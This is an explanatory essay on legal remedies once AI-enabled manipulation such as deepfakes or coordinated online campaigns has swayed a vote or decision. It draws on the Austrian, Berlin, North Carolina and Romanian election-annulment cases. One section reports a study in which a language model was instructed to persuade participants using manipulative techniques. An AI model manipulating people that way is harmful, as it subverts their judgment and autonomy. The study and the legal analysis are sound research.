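# Remedies after AI-enabled manipulation has changed an outcome

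## What can be done once a manipulated result stands

AI-enabled manipulation is the use of artificial intelligence to influence people or systems by deceptive or hidden means, whether by making the content, running the accounts or doing the persuading. Much of the work on it concerns prevention, such as labeling synthetic video or removing fake accounts. Remedies become the issue when the manipulation is discovered only after officials have counted the votes, a trade has settled or a ministry has made its decision. Someone with authority over the result must then choose whether to cancel it, put things back as they were, make someone pay, or leave it alone. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election in 2024 over an online campaign, and stock exchanges cancel some suspect trades and let others stand. Most of the relevant law is older than generative AI and developed from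 cases of forged leaflets, illegal votes and swindled sellers.

### Manipulation, persuasion and tampering

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion, a category that covers any influence aimed at what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion, another kind, is open about its goal and offers facts, reasons and evidence, and it succeeds only if these survive the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation avoids that scrutiny by exploiting biases or misrepresenting the facts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, make nearly the same distinction. Ordinary advertising falls on the lawful side, even when AI tailors the message to the customer, provided that it uses no hidden or deceptive technique.

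According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. A charity appeal that frightens people with accurate figures, for example, is hard to classify. A deepfake, which is AI-generated or AI-altered audio, image or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not, is usually an easier case, because passing it off as genuine is hard to defend as honest argument.

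Even clear manipulation may not break the law. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act applies only if four conditions all hold. Someone must market, put into service or use an AI system. The system must deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must aim to materially distort behaviour, or have that effect, so that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Significant harm must also result, or be reasonably likely to.

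Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which every attempt at manipulation involves because it tries to subvert a person's judgment, from outcome harm, which arises only if the attempt works and leaves someone worse off. In nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, they had Google's Gemini 3 Pro argue one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. In some conditions, they instructed it to use manipulative techniques. The model shifted beliefs and behaviour, but the frequency of its manipulative cues did not consistently predict its success, and the measure of success counted people moved by good arguments together with people moved by manipulation. A campaign can be plainly manipulative and change nothing, so whoever rules on the result has to decide whether the attempt alone is reason enough to undo it.

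Tampering, such as altering a tally or rewriting a ledger entry, makes the record false. After manipulation the record is usually true, because the voters did cast those votes and the seller did agree to that price. The fault lies in what led them to do so. A recount can therefore expose a false tally but cannot correct for a deepfake's influence on voters. Some US states require a recount before a candidate may contest an election, though the *Election Law Manual*, a reference work on such disputes, notes that the requirement typically does not extend to allegations of fraud or illegality.

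### Four responses to one spoiled vote

Suppose a sailing club votes on whether to sell its training yacht to a dealer for £40,000. Two days before the vote, the members' chat group receives a fake video in which the treasurer appears to say that the hull is rotten and the insurer is about to withdraw cover. A member who secretly owns the dealership made it with an AI tool. The club votes to sell by 161 to 149, so the sale would have failed if seven of those in favour had voted against it. The dealer pays and collects the yacht, and six weeks later the fraud comes out.

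In 2023, while members of the US actors' union SAG-AFTRA were voting on a contract with the film studios, an unknown person circulated a deepfake of the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, urging them to reject it. In *Written Testimony of Duncan Crabtree-Ireland*, Crabtree-Ireland (2024) told a Senate subcommittee that the caption carried a disclaimer in fine print that many members never saw. Many contacted him to ask why he opposed his own contract. Members ratified the contract anyway, so nobody had to decide what to do about a vote whose outcome a deepfake had changed.

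Annulment is an authority's declaration that a result has no legal effect, usually followed by a repeat of the process. In the sailing club's case, a court or arbitrator would declare the vote void, and the members would vote again, this time knowing about the video. American labour law already provides for this in workplace votes on union representation. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that oversees these votes, sets one aside if objectionable conduct may have affected the outcome. The NLRB's *Election-related content* page gives the example of untruthful statements made with forged documents, where employees cannot recognise the propaganda for what it is. Ordinary campaign lies are not enough. In a federal appeals case, Chief Judge Lively quoted the Board's 1982 decision to stop probing "the truth or falsity of the parties' campaign statements" and to intervene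 over forgery. The rule is not about AI, but a convincing fake of the treasurer looks much more like a forged document than an exaggerated leaflet.

The second vote would not recreate the first one without the video, because some members will have left, others will have joined, and all of them will have heard about the scandal. *Accuracy Counts*, a note in the New York University Law Review on elections that include illegal votes, explains that certifying the result may deny victory to the true winner, while a new election "leaves the choice to a changed electorate."

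Rollback restores a system or record to its state before the manipulation, without repeating the process. For example, if a manipulated vote led a club to sell its yacht to a dealer for £40,000, the club would take back the yacht, return the money, and strike the sale from its books. This is quick and spares everyone another campaign, but it gives the members who opposed the sale the result they wanted, even though they might have lost an honest vote.

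Compensation is payment to those harmed while the result stands. In this case, the sale holds and the forger pays the club for what it lost. Such payments are uncommon when AI causes harm. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of responses to many kinds of AI incidents, found compensation in 65 incidents (6.13%), paid mainly by AI companies.

The last possibility is to leave the result in place. The dealer keeps the yacht and the club receives nothing, though it may still issue a correction or expel the forger. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), which classifies what people obtain when they challenge an AI system, has a category for such outcomes, covering both public statements without substantive action and no action at all. This is often a failure, but if the club had voted 290 to 20, leaving the sale alone might well be the sensible course.

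Courts that review government decisions sometimes have an option between cancelling a decision and simply letting it stand. An American court can cancel an unlawful decision (vacatur) or return it to the agency for reconsideration while it remains in force. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) weighs these two remedies for decisions that officials made with the help of AI, where the problem is unlawful administration rather than manipulation. If an AI system has processed claims in bulk, cancelling every decision at once may be impractical or harmful, so returning them to the agency may be better. But if the system systematically refused benefits to people entitled to them, the court may have to cancel the decisions.

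### What the remedy is meant to achieve

People who demand that someone "put it right" may want to restore the earlier position, compensate the victims, or keep the wrongdoer from profiting. A single remedy seldom does all three.

Suppose the yacht was worth £55,000, and the club spent £3,000 hiring another boat for its summer courses. Returning the yacht in exchange for the price undoes the sale but leaves the club £3,000 short, which only a payment can cover. If the yacht cannot be returned, the payment has to rise to £18,000. The forger's gain is £15,000. Taking a wrongdoer's profit is called disgorgement, whether or not victims are paid from it. A fine or an expulsion goes further by punishing the forger. Without some such step, a forger who hands back the yacht loses only the bargain and can try again at another club.

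Under the AI Act, a company that engages in a prohibited practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fine may deter future manipulation, but it doesn't reverse the decision a manipulated person made or compensate that person.

The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, worked out how restoration and payment fit together for wrongs between states. Its draft articles put restitution first, with compensation for any damage that restitution does not make good. The Commission found that restitution was used in a narrow sense, restoring the situation that existed before the wrong, and a wider one, creating the situation that would exist now if the wrong had never happened. It chose the narrow sense, in part because that does not require working out what would have happened without the wrong.

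After a manipulated vote, it is easy to see why a remedy would aim to restore the position before the vote. Records show that the club owned a yacht then, but what would have happened without the video depends on how 310 people would have voted, and they may not know themselves.

### Finality and the innocent third party

Finality is the principle that a completed result should stay settled so that people can rely on it. Winners take office, sign contracts and spend money, and each step makes the result harder to reverse. If any flaw could reopen a result at any time, every loser would have a reason to keep looking for one. Election law therefore sets time limits on challenges. The *Election Law Manual* links these limits to finality and to the need for new office holders to take over effectively. Repeat elections are correspondingly rare. The National Task Force on Election Crises' *Election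 Redos Explainer* (2024) puts them at less than 0.02% of US federal races over the past quarter century. This rate shows how reluctant American authorities are to repeat a vote, but it is weak evidence of how many results deserved it.

The objection to reversal is stronger when the loss would fall on a third party who took no part in the manipulation. Suppose that before the fraud was discovered, the dealer resold the yacht to an unsuspecting family. The club and the family are both blameless, but only one can have the yacht. *Appraising the Market Overt Exception* quotes Lord Justice Denning's description of this conflict in a 1949 English case. He described it as one between protecting property, so that nobody can pass on a better title than they have, and protecting commerce, so that a person who pays in good faith, without notice of the defect, gets a good title.

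Under British law, part of the conflict depends on timing. Section 23 of the Sale of Goods Act 1979, in *Part III Effects of the Contract*, covers sellers whose title is voidable, meaning valid until someone with the right to cancel it does so. A buyer who purchases in good faith before the cancellation keeps the goods. If fraud made the club's sale voidable, the family's position under this section depends on whether the club cancelled before the dealer resold the yacht. The club could therefore lose the yacht because it spent six weeks unaware of the manipulation.

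Under international law, the outcome depends more on the circumstances of each case. The International Law Commission asked whether the third party acted in good faith and without notice of the claim. It cited a 1933 arbitration over forests in Central Rhodope, in which the arbitrator refused to order the forests' return, partly because others had since acquired rights in them and partly because the forests had changed.

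Voters can be third parties too. A post on the US law blog The Volokh Conspiracy describes a dispute in Harris County, Texas, where local officials had allowed curbside voting that the state's attorney general considered illegal. The challengers sued after early voting had ended. A federal judge refused to throw out ballots cast in reliance on official guidance, and suggested that the ruling would have been different if the challengers had sued before voting began. The case involved neither AI nor manipulation, but annulling a vote over a deepfake raises the same problem, because it also discards the ballots of people who never watched the deepfake.

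### Proportionality

Courts in many countries handle such conflicts with a proportionality test. The remedy must serve its aim, be the mildest that would do so, and do no more harm than good.

While the dealer still has the yacht, an order to return it easily passes the test, since only the person who cheated loses. Once the family has it, each part of the test becomes harder to pass. A fresh vote on its own would serve no purpose, because the club no longer has a yacht to keep or sell. Taking the boat from the family would serve the club's aim, but £18,000 from the forger might do so equally well without hurting anyone innocent. If the forger has no money, either the family or the club must bear the loss, and the choice between them depends on the third part of the test.

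The test for undoing a result can favour one side. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state can avoid restitution as too burdensome only if the burden would be "out of all proportion" to the benefit of restitution over compensation, and doubtful cases are decided for the injured side. A court that put more weight on finality would lean towards letting the result stand.

Minimum interference applies the second part of the test to the result itself, so a remedy should undo no more of the result than the wrong requires. If the club also elected a new secretary that evening, and the video did not affect that choice, the secretary stays in office. The Commission's draft similarly requires restitution "to the extent that" it is possible and proportionate, so an obstacle to restoring one part does not remove the duty to restore the rest.

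### Five questions for comparing cases

Elections, share trades and digital ledgers have different rules, so a remedy that works for one may be useless for another. Five questions can be used to compare them.

1. What was undone? It may be the whole result, one part of it, or only the wrongdoer's gain.
2. Who decided? A court, a regulator, a private operator and the participants themselves have different powers, and some of them have a stake in the answer.
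3. How soon? The club that acts before the resale has choices that it lacks a day later.
4. On what proof? This includes the outcome test, the legal question whether an irregularity changed, probably changed or could have changed the result. The labour board's "may have affected" is a low bar. A rule that demanded proof of seven changed minds would be a very high one.
5. Who bore the cost? It can fall on the manipulator, on the victims, on a buyer who knew nothing, or on voters who have to turn out again.

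## How courts decide whether an election must be repeated

A court that finds an irregularity in an election usually applies the outcome test, considering whether the irregularity changed the result or could have changed it. The fullest recent account of the test is the Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). The Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, wrote the report after Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024. The report compares the law of the Commission's member states and sets out when a court should be able to annul an election, but it does not rule on the Romanian case.

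Under the Commission's code of good practice, an appeal body must have the power to annul an election "where irregularities may have affected the outcome." A repeat discards every honest ballot along with the tainted ones, so the test limits repeats to elections that the wrong candidate may have won. It also stops a loser from forcing a repeat because one polling station opened late. The Commission warned that annulments over minor misconduct could cause mistrust and lower turnout at the repeat votes. In a Bulgarian case, the European Court of Human Rights held that cancelling a result over minor or purely formal faults may infringe the right to free elections.

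Under this test, the Commission considers an irregularity's effect on the result more important than its gravity. One outrageous fault may therefore not be enough to justify a repeat, although several small faults may be if their combined effect is large enough. The drawback is that a candidate who cheats and wins by a landslide keeps the office unless another rule removes them.

### How likely a different result must be

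Countries that accept the outcome test still disagree about how much a challenger must show. In Norway and Romania, according to the Commission, the judge must find it more likely than not that the irregularities affected the result. In Mexico, a possible effect is enough. Estonia, South Korea and Serbia also accept a possible effect, but it must be substantial or significant. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court requires a concrete and not entirely remote possibility of an effect, judged by general life experience. Austria's court requires only that officials broke a rule meant to prevent manipulation and that the breach affected enough votes to matter, so a challenger doesn't have to show that any manipulation took place.

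The choice of standard could decide a case like the sailing club's, where seven changed votes would have reversed the result. Suppose 40 of the members who voted to sell had watched the fake video. A court that required only a possibility that the video decided the vote could annul the sale, because 40 is more than seven. A court that required a probability would need reason to believe that the video had changed at least seven of those 40 votes. If the evidence suggested that it had changed about one in ten, or four votes, that court would let the sale stand.

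The Commission wants a high threshold, met only when irregularities raise "genuine and objective doubts as to the veracity of the election result," but it considers requiring proof of an actual effect too strict. A court must still base its decision on clearly established facts about the irregularities themselves. The challenger normally carries the burden of proof. A court that acts on its own initiative must explain what evidence convinced it.

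The wording of a national rule only roughly indicates how readily judges will annul an election. The Commission lists Mexico among the countries where a possible effect on the result is enough for annulment, yet in 2022 Mexico's electoral tribunal set a high standard of proof. The challengers fully proved only that two public servants took part in campaign events. The tribunal found this neither widespread nor systematic, and let the result stand.

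### Austria 2016: enough votes to matter

On 22 May 2016, Alexander Van der Bellen beat Norbert Hofer in the runoff for the Austrian presidency by 30,863 votes. Hofer's side challenged the handling of postal ballots. The Constitutional Court had four weeks to decide and heard 90 witnesses. It found that officials in 14 districts had broken the counting rules, for example by opening envelopes too early or without the full electoral board, whose members the political parties nominate. The case did not involve AI, and the court had no evidence that anyone had tampered with a vote.

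The Austrian Constitutional Court's *Runoff Election of the Federal President must be repeated* (2016) reports that breaches affected 77,926 postal votes. Moving one vote from the winner, Van der Bellen, to the loser, Hofer, narrows the gap by two, so 15,432 misattributed votes would have been enough to reverse the result. The number of irregular votes was about five times that, and the court annulled the runoff. According to the court's English summary of the judgment (2016), about 41,000 of the irregular votes were for Van der Bellen. More than a third of those would have had to be Hofer votes for Hofer to have been the true winner.

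Two mathematicians, Neuwirth and Schachermayer (2016), estimated the chance that Hofer had really won in *Some Statistics concerning the Austrian Presidential Election 2016*. They used a count of 77,769 irregular votes in 11 districts and treated three more districts as doubtful. In the 106 districts without violations, Hofer's vote at the polling stations closely predicted his postal vote, so they fitted a line to that relationship to predict his true postal vote in the 11 irregular districts. Officials had counted 34,479 postal votes for him there, and he would have needed 49,911 to win. Under the model, the chance that he had received that many was about one in 7.6 billion, or one in 19 million if the three doubtful districts also counted as irregular.

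Probabilities this small depend heavily on the model, which assumes that the irregular districts behaved like the others. But even a very large error would leave Hofer's chances remote. Under a more-likely-than-not standard, the court would almost certainly have upheld the May result.

The Austrian Constitutional Court refused to estimate probabilities because nobody can fully verify a postal ballot after an unauthorised person has slit it open. If challengers had to prove tampering, they might need evidence that the officials who broke the rule had destroyed. In a later account, the court describes a decades-old practice of annulling in such cases without speculating about what really happened. This practice gives officials a strong incentive to follow the rules, but it can also annul a national election whose result was almost certainly correct.

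A separate ground for the annulment was the interior ministry's decades-old practice of passing early results to the media before the polls closed. In this election, the Austrian Press Agency sent out a report hours before closing that implied Hofer was likely to win. The court held that, in such a close race, such reports may have influenced the outcome. This part of the ruling is closer to a case of online manipulation than the part about envelopes, because it concerned what voters heard before they voted.

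Defective glue on the postal ballots delayed the repeat election from October to 4 December. Van der Bellen won again, this time by 348,231 votes, according to IFES's *Election for Austrian Presidency*. His second win does not prove that the May count was correct, because voters had six more months to change their minds.

### Berlin 2021: one polling day, two remedies

On 26 September 2021, Berliners voted in a referendum and in elections for the federal parliament (the Bundestag), the city-state's parliament and their borough assemblies. Many polling stations ran out of ballot papers, and the Berlin marathon, held the same day, helped to delay fresh supplies. Some officials handed out ballots meant for another borough, and others photocopied ballots. These failures were organisational and involved neither manipulation nor AI.

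Figures in the judgment of the Berlin Constitutional Court (2022) help explain the long queues. The election office had estimated that each voter would need a booth for three minutes, so one booth could serve 200 people in a day. The average polling station had 2.36 booths, enough for about 470 voters, and about 435 came. That left little spare capacity for a morning rush, or for people who needed longer than three minutes to cast up to six votes on five ballot papers.

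The Berlin court declared the state and borough elections invalid throughout the city. The state election office had challenged only the constituency vote in two of 78 constituencies, though one of the parties had challenged nearly the whole election. Berlin repeated both elections on 12 February 2023.

The country's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, chose a narrower remedy for the Bundestag vote, which was held in the same polling stations on the same day. *Bundestag elections must be repeated in 455 of 2,256 polling districts* (2023) explains that the judges first considered whether the errors could have affected the allocation of seats. The Social Democrats would have gained a seat with 802 more party votes. The judges thought it rather likely that some people had not voted because of queues of over an hour, interruptions and late openings, and they saw a concrete possibility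 that these people would have supplied the 802 votes. Some errors failed this test, such as ballots cast by a few people who had no right to vote in the federal election. No seat would have moved even if all of them had chosen the same party.

The court then applied the principle of minimum interference to decide how much of the vote to repeat. It could establish errors in only 339 of the city's 2,256 polling districts, or 15%. Most voters had used polling stations with no discernible errors, so the court saw no basis for annulling the whole Berlin vote. It would do so only if the errors were so serious that leaving the elected members in their seats appeared intolerable. The repeat covered 455 districts rather than 339, largely because officials had counted postal votes from neighbouring districts together.

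The federal judges explained why their ruling differed from the Berlin court's. The elections formed different parliaments under different laws, and some faults, such as the photocopied ballots, occurred only in the state election. Above all, the Berlin court had presumed that errors affected 88 of the 147 seats in the state parliament, or 60%. The Federal Constitutional Court (2024) declined to hear a complaint against the Berlin judgment.

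Repeating an election in only some districts can cause problems. People who have moved since the first vote may vote twice or not at all, a risk that the federal judges accepted. The Federal Returning Officer's *Repeat of the 2021 Bundestag election* (2024) warned that the Berlin repeat could also shift seats in other German states. Voters in the affected districts already know how everyone else voted and can adjust their own vote. The Venice Commission generally wants annulment limited to the affected areas, but for this reason it makes an exception where tactical voting would prevent a fair result.

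In Austria, the rules on postal voting made a partial repeat impossible. A person who requested a postal ballot in Linz could use it to vote in person in Salzburg. If only Linz repeated its election, that person could vote again there while the Salzburg vote still counted. The court could not separate such voters from the rest, so the whole country had to vote again.

### North Carolina 2018: proof of the fraud, but not of its effect

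In November 2018, the Republican Mark Harris led the Democrat Dan McCready by 905 votes in North Carolina's 9th congressional district, but the North Carolina State Board of Elections refused to certify the result. The board's *Investigation of Election Irregularities Affecting Counties Within the 9th Congressional District* (2019) explains why. McCrae Dowless, a local political operative, had run an illegal postal ballot operation, funded mainly by the Harris campaign. He paid workers in cash to collect ballot requests and ballots and to falsify witness certificates. The scheme relied on photocopied forms and door-to-door visits, and used no AI.

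The board's figures show how hard it would have been to prove that the fraud decided the race. In Bladen and Robeson, the two counties where Dowless concentrated the operation, Harris received 679 postal votes and McCready 661. If officials had thrown out all of these, Harris would still have led by 887. To change the result by altering ballots alone, Dowless's workers would have had to turn at least 453 McCready votes into Harris votes. They could also have withheld ballots. In the two counties, 1,169 people requested a postal ballot and then did not vote at all, a far higher rate than elsewhere in the district. But McCready would have needed almost nine in ten of those missing votes to win. Altered and missing ballots together could have changed the result, but nobody could determine whether they had.

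North Carolina law allows an election to be repeated without a finding that irregularities were large enough to change the outcome. Under the General Assembly's *New elections*, the board may order a repeat on any of four grounds if at least four of its members agree. Three of them apply the outcome test, requiring that enough ineligible people voted, enough eligible people were unable to vote, or other irregularities were large enough to change the outcome. The fourth applies when irregularities are extensive enough to "taint the results of the entire election" and cast doubt on its fairness.

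The board unanimously relied on this last ground. It found that establishing the precise number of ballots affected was "neither required nor possible." One reason was that people had worked to hide the facts. Dowless had given a witness a written script for refusing to testify, and the Harris campaign had failed to hand over documents the board had demanded. If the board had insisted on an exact count, the people who hid evidence would have benefited from hiding it. Near the end of the hearing, Harris also called for a new election.

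The numerical grounds work well when the facts are simple. Carolina Public Press reported on a 2025 local election in Carteret County, North Carolina, that was decided by one vote after poll workers wrongly turned away two eligible voters. Because the lost votes outnumbered the margin, they could have changed the result, and the authorities ordered a new election for March 2026.

A taint rule is useful against manipulators who conceal what they did, but it is easier to abuse because a losing side can allege unfairness without specifying how many votes were affected. North Carolina limits this risk by requiring four board votes for a new election. Its 2019 decision also followed four days of public testimony that left no serious doubt that the fraud had happened, though its effect remained uncertain. The German federal judges likewise refused to presume errors at polling stations whose records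 mentioned none, although they too were willing to act without proof that the errors had changed the result.

The two legal systems differ more sharply on how much of an election to repeat. In North Carolina, a new election must cover the entire area of the original one, so all eight counties in the district had to vote again because of fraud concentrated in two. A repeated congressional election there also requires new primaries, which can change the candidates. A narrower repeat would have fit the principle of minimum interference better, but voters in the two counties would have known the totals everywhere else and in effect chosen the member of Congress for all eight.

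### When the winner is already in office

North Carolina's board acted before it had certified a winner, and Austria's court ruled before the new president took office. Manipulation discovered later is harder to remedy. The Venice Commission recommends allowing three to five days to lodge an appeal and another three to five for the first decision, so that the winner can take office promptly. It accepts that disputes over campaigning or campaign finance may need longer. Five days is very little time to trace the owner of a network of fake accounts, although it may be enough to establish simpler facts, such as who opened certain envelopes.

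The Commission found no clear international standard for annulling a result after the deadlines have passed. Countries differ on whether they allow it once the winner has taken office. The Commission sees a case for reopening a result when evidence of manipulation emerges late, because "democratic governance is not possible if elections are manipulated." But once the winner is in office, it would reserve annulment for exceptional cases, such as criminal conduct during the campaign or the count. It also wants these rules written into law beforehand, because a court that invents them after the vote can easily appear to be choosing the winner.

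Berlin's state parliament had been sitting for a year when the court declared its election invalid. The ruling applied only to the future, which protected people who had relied on the parliament's decisions. The *Fragen-Antwort-Katalog zu den Wiederholungswahlen am 12. Februar 2023* (2023), the city's official guide to the repeat, explains that the parliament and the government kept their powers in the meantime. A body with a defective mandate therefore governed for more than a year. The repeat did not begin a new term, so the members it elected served only the rest of the old one. The repeat of the federal election came even later, on 11 February 2024, more than halfway through the Bundestag's four-year term.

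The Commission would leave the previous office holders in place between an annulment and the new vote, unless the constitution clearly provides for replacements. When the Commission surveyed its members in 2009, most of them allowed a candidate whose violations had caused an annulment to stand again. In Sweden, the parties by custom do not renominate such a candidate.

### Why campaign wrongs are harder to measure

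Courts can often work out how many votes an error in voting or counting affected. The Commission's examples of such errors include lost ballots, double voting and ballot papers that omit a party. Officials may know the number already, or they can estimate it by comparing the district with similar ones where nothing went wrong, much as Neuwirth and Schachermayer did for Austria. The number also limits how much the error can have changed the result. If a clerk loses 300 ballots and the margin is 5,000, the loss cannot have changed the winner.

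A misleading campaign leaves no identifiable set of affected ballots for a court to count. Because the ballot is secret, no one can match the people who saw a video with the votes they cast, and many of them would have voted the same way regardless. The size of the audience sets an upper limit on the direct effect, but the limit is often too high to be useful. Suppose two million people watched a deepfake before an election decided by 30,000 votes. If a court asked only whether 15,001 of them could have changed sides, the answer would nearly always be yes, and almost any widely shared fake could overturn a close election. If the court instead required proof that the fake probably changed the result, hardly any challenge would succeed, because the challenger would need to show how many viewers had changed their vote.

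The Commission acknowledges the problem but offers no formula for resolving it. It argues that rules on campaign conduct, transparency and spending would lose their force if no violation, however serious, could ever lead to annulment. A judge in such a case must explain the method and evidence with particular care, and may not rely on secret intelligence alone. The Commission also distinguishes unlawful funding and hidden sponsorship from the content of a candidate's messages, which it currently finds hard to see as a ground for annulment.

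Austria's ruling on the leaked results is a partial precedent, since it concerned information that reached voters. But the ministry's breach was easy to prove, and in its published reasoning the court relied on the closeness of the race and did not estimate how many voters the leak had swayed. If judges applied the same reasoning to online campaigns, a challenger might have to prove only a violation and a narrow margin.

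### Clauses in Norway and Malta

Norway amended its constitution in 2022 to deal with election emergencies. If extraordinary events have "prevented a significant portion of the electorate from voting," the sitting parliament may order a new election by a two-thirds majority. According to the Commission, such events include cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns. Parliament may repeat the election only as far as necessary to give people the chance to vote.

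The clause would cover a fake announcement, in an election official's voice, that the polls had closed or moved, if it kept enough people at home. As worded, it would not cover a deepfake that led people to vote for a different candidate, because nothing prevented them from voting. It also leaves the decision to politicians, some of whom may have just lost their seats. The two-thirds requirement is the main protection against their self-interest.

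Malta's constitution comes closer to covering manipulated opinion. Under Article 56, the Constitutional Court may annul an election because of foreign influence if it is reasonable to suppose that the influence affected the result. The court would not need to find that anyone had been kept from voting, or count the voters who changed their minds. It would have to establish that the influence was foreign, so annulling an election over a domestic campaign that used the same fake video, with the same effect on voters, would require a different legal ground.

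## Romania 2024: a presidential election annulled over an online campaign

Romania had no clause like Norway's or Malta's. Article 146(f) of its constitution makes the Constitutional Court responsible for ensuring that presidential elections follow the proper procedure and for confirming the results, but it does not mention annulment. In December 2024, two days before a presidential runoff, the court relied on this general power to annul the whole election. It objected to an online campaign, mainly on TikTok, that had promoted a little-known candidate who finished first in the first round. It did not dispute the vote count.

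### From the first round to the annulment

The candidate, Călin Georgescu, ran as an independent. He won the first round on 24 November 2024 with more than two million votes, or 22.94%, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025). Polls had not predicted this result. Elena Lasconi, the leader of a small reformist party, came second with 19.18% and qualified for the runoff against him, scheduled for 8 December. The prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, won 19.15% and missed the runoff by 2,740 votes.

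On 27 November, two other candidates asked the Constitutional Court to annul the first round, alleging that rivals had broken the campaign finance rules and deceived voters. The next day, the court ordered a recount of every ballot, and President Klaus Iohannis called a meeting of the Supreme Council of National Defence, which brings together the heads of the security services and senior ministers. The council announced afterwards that it had seen signs of cyberattacks aimed at the election. It also said that TikTok had given massive exposure and preferential treatment to one candidate, whose identity was clear although the council did not name him. His videos, it said, lacked the label that identified him as a presidential candidate.

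On 2 December, the court confirmed the first-round result and allowed the runoff to go ahead. The recount had checked the accuracy of the tally but did not address the allegations about TikTok.

Two days later, Iohannis declassified the intelligence notes behind the council's statement. They came from the foreign and domestic intelligence services, the interior ministry's internal protection directorate and the state's special telecommunications service. On 6 December, the court took up the matter on its own initiative and unanimously annulled the entire electoral process in Decision 32. Romanians abroad had already begun voting in the runoff. The Central Electoral Bureau, which runs Romanian elections, ordered all voting to stop and closed the polling offices.

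The court also told the government to set a new date and restart the whole election, and it kept Iohannis in office until a successor could take the oath. An online campaign reaches the whole country, so the court could not have confined the repeat to certain districts, as the German judges did in Berlin. But it could have repeated the first round with the same candidates. Instead it went back to the nominations, which reopened the question of who could stand and meant that the candidates from 24 November might not all be on the next ballot.

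### The court's three grounds

*Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) summarises Decision 32 in English. The court found that the campaign had manipulated voters and destroyed the candidates' equality of opportunity. It gave three main reasons, and the evidence was stronger for some than for others.

One ground for the annulment was the hidden use of digital technology and artificial intelligence. The court held that a candidate had gained from aggressive promotion that exploited social media algorithms and got round electoral law. The evidence came from the declassified notes, in which the domestic intelligence service described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. TikTok recommends videos partly based on how other users have reacted to them, so accounts that coordinate their likes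 and comments can push videos to people who never looked for them. The notes gave the services' conclusions without the data an outsider would need to check how the services had counted the accounts or who controlled them.

The court also cited unlabelled advertising as a ground for annulling the election. Romania's law on presidential elections, Law 370/2004, requires campaign material to be labelled as such, and many videos that promoted Georgescu had no label. This breach was the easiest to prove, because anyone could see that the labels were missing. It was harder to tell who had been obliged to add them, because a video that a campaign paid for is an advertisement but one that an admirer posted unprompted may not be.

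The remaining ground was campaign finance. Georgescu had declared a campaign budget of zero lei to the electoral authority. The court compared this with the paid promotion described in the notes, and with what it called common knowledge, that campaigns are expensive. According to the notes, a single TikTok user had given other users about $381,000 in the month before the vote. The declaration was hard to believe, and the court held that he had violated the campaign finance rules. But in Dobrescu's summary, the court also described the situation as one that "raises suspicions" of non-compliance, which is weaker than finding a violation. Suspicion does not meet the standard in the Venice Commission's report, published seven weeks later, which requires clearly established facts.

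Decision 32 did not estimate how many people saw the videos or changed their vote because of them. It also did not explain why the result would probably have been different without the breaches, although the Commission lists Romania among the countries that apply a more-likely-than-not standard in the outcome test.

### How much AI was involved

Decision 32 refers to artificial intelligence several times, always alongside "digital technologies". Neither Dobrescu's summary nor the European Court's account of the decision mentions a specific AI-generated video, AI-operated account, or deepfake. The closest thing to AI in the evidence is TikTok's recommendation system, which uses machine learning. But TikTok runs the same system for every video, and the complaint was that people had manipulated it.

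The court did not show that AI-enabled manipulation took place, though it may well have. Romania is a precedent for annulling an election over covert online promotion, which AI could make much cheaper, but the case does not prove that AI had already manipulated an electorate by 2024.

Romanian institutions differ in whether they mention AI when describing the case. When the Presidential Administration restated the three grounds in November 2026, it referred to the opaque use of social media algorithms but did not mention AI, according to Rachieru's *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report on the annulment* (2026). Earlier that month, the Constitutional Court's president, Simina Tănăsescu, said the annulment had drawn the world's attention to the risks of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, according to Ilie's *Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din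 2024* (2026).

The legal result does not depend on which description is right. The labelling and spending rules apply to a video whether a person or a machine made it, so a court can enforce them without proof that AI was involved. This is an advantage because it is often hard to establish how someone made a clip.

### A court acting without a complaint

The Venice Commission declined to judge the facts of the Romanian case, but several of its recommendations address what was unusual about it.

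The court annulled the election on its own initiative, which international standards neither require nor forbid. In most countries, a court reviews an election only when a candidate, a party or a group of voters complains. The Commission was not persuaded by the argument that a duty to oversee elections would be ineffective if a court that learned of major fraud had to wait for a complaint. Losing candidates can be expected to complain if there is evidence, as two did in Romania. Complaints also have strict time limits, which would mean little if the court could step in after they had expired. And courts normally cannot choose their cases, which is one of the main limits on their power. The Commission called annulment on a court's own initiative "an enormous power" and would allow it, if at all, only in exceptional circumstances and under clear rules.

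The circumstances could count as exceptional, since the election was two days from its end and newspapers were reporting new intelligence. The case for clear rules is weaker, because Article 146(f) is a general clause. Article 52 of Law 370/2004 regulates annulment in detail, but for cases that electoral competitors bring, and the Commission noted that the judgment did not mention it.

The court had also confirmed the same result four days earlier. On this point, the Commission reported only that the court cited new information to justify the change. The Commission generally accepts that a final decision may be reopened for convincing reasons. The notes became public on 4 December, but the defence council had announced their main contents on 28 November, before the court confirmed the result.

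### Hearing the candidates

The Commission holds that a court acting on its own initiative must still give the people affected a chance to submit their views and evidence. It allows some flexibility because election disputes have to be settled quickly, but considers "some form of hearing or consultation" necessary. The court has to involve the candidates, since no complainant will do so.

Georgescu told the European Court that he had been unable to refute the accusations against him. *Administrația Prezidențială răspunde raportului AUR privind anularea alegerilor din 2024* (Pușcaș, 2026) reports that the Presidential Administration, which defends the annulment, conceded in 2026 that electoral law had gaps on the right to a defence. Time was short, but European case law accepts a written procedure in place of an oral hearing. A day for written submissions might have shown whether Georgescu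 had any answer to the question about his spending.

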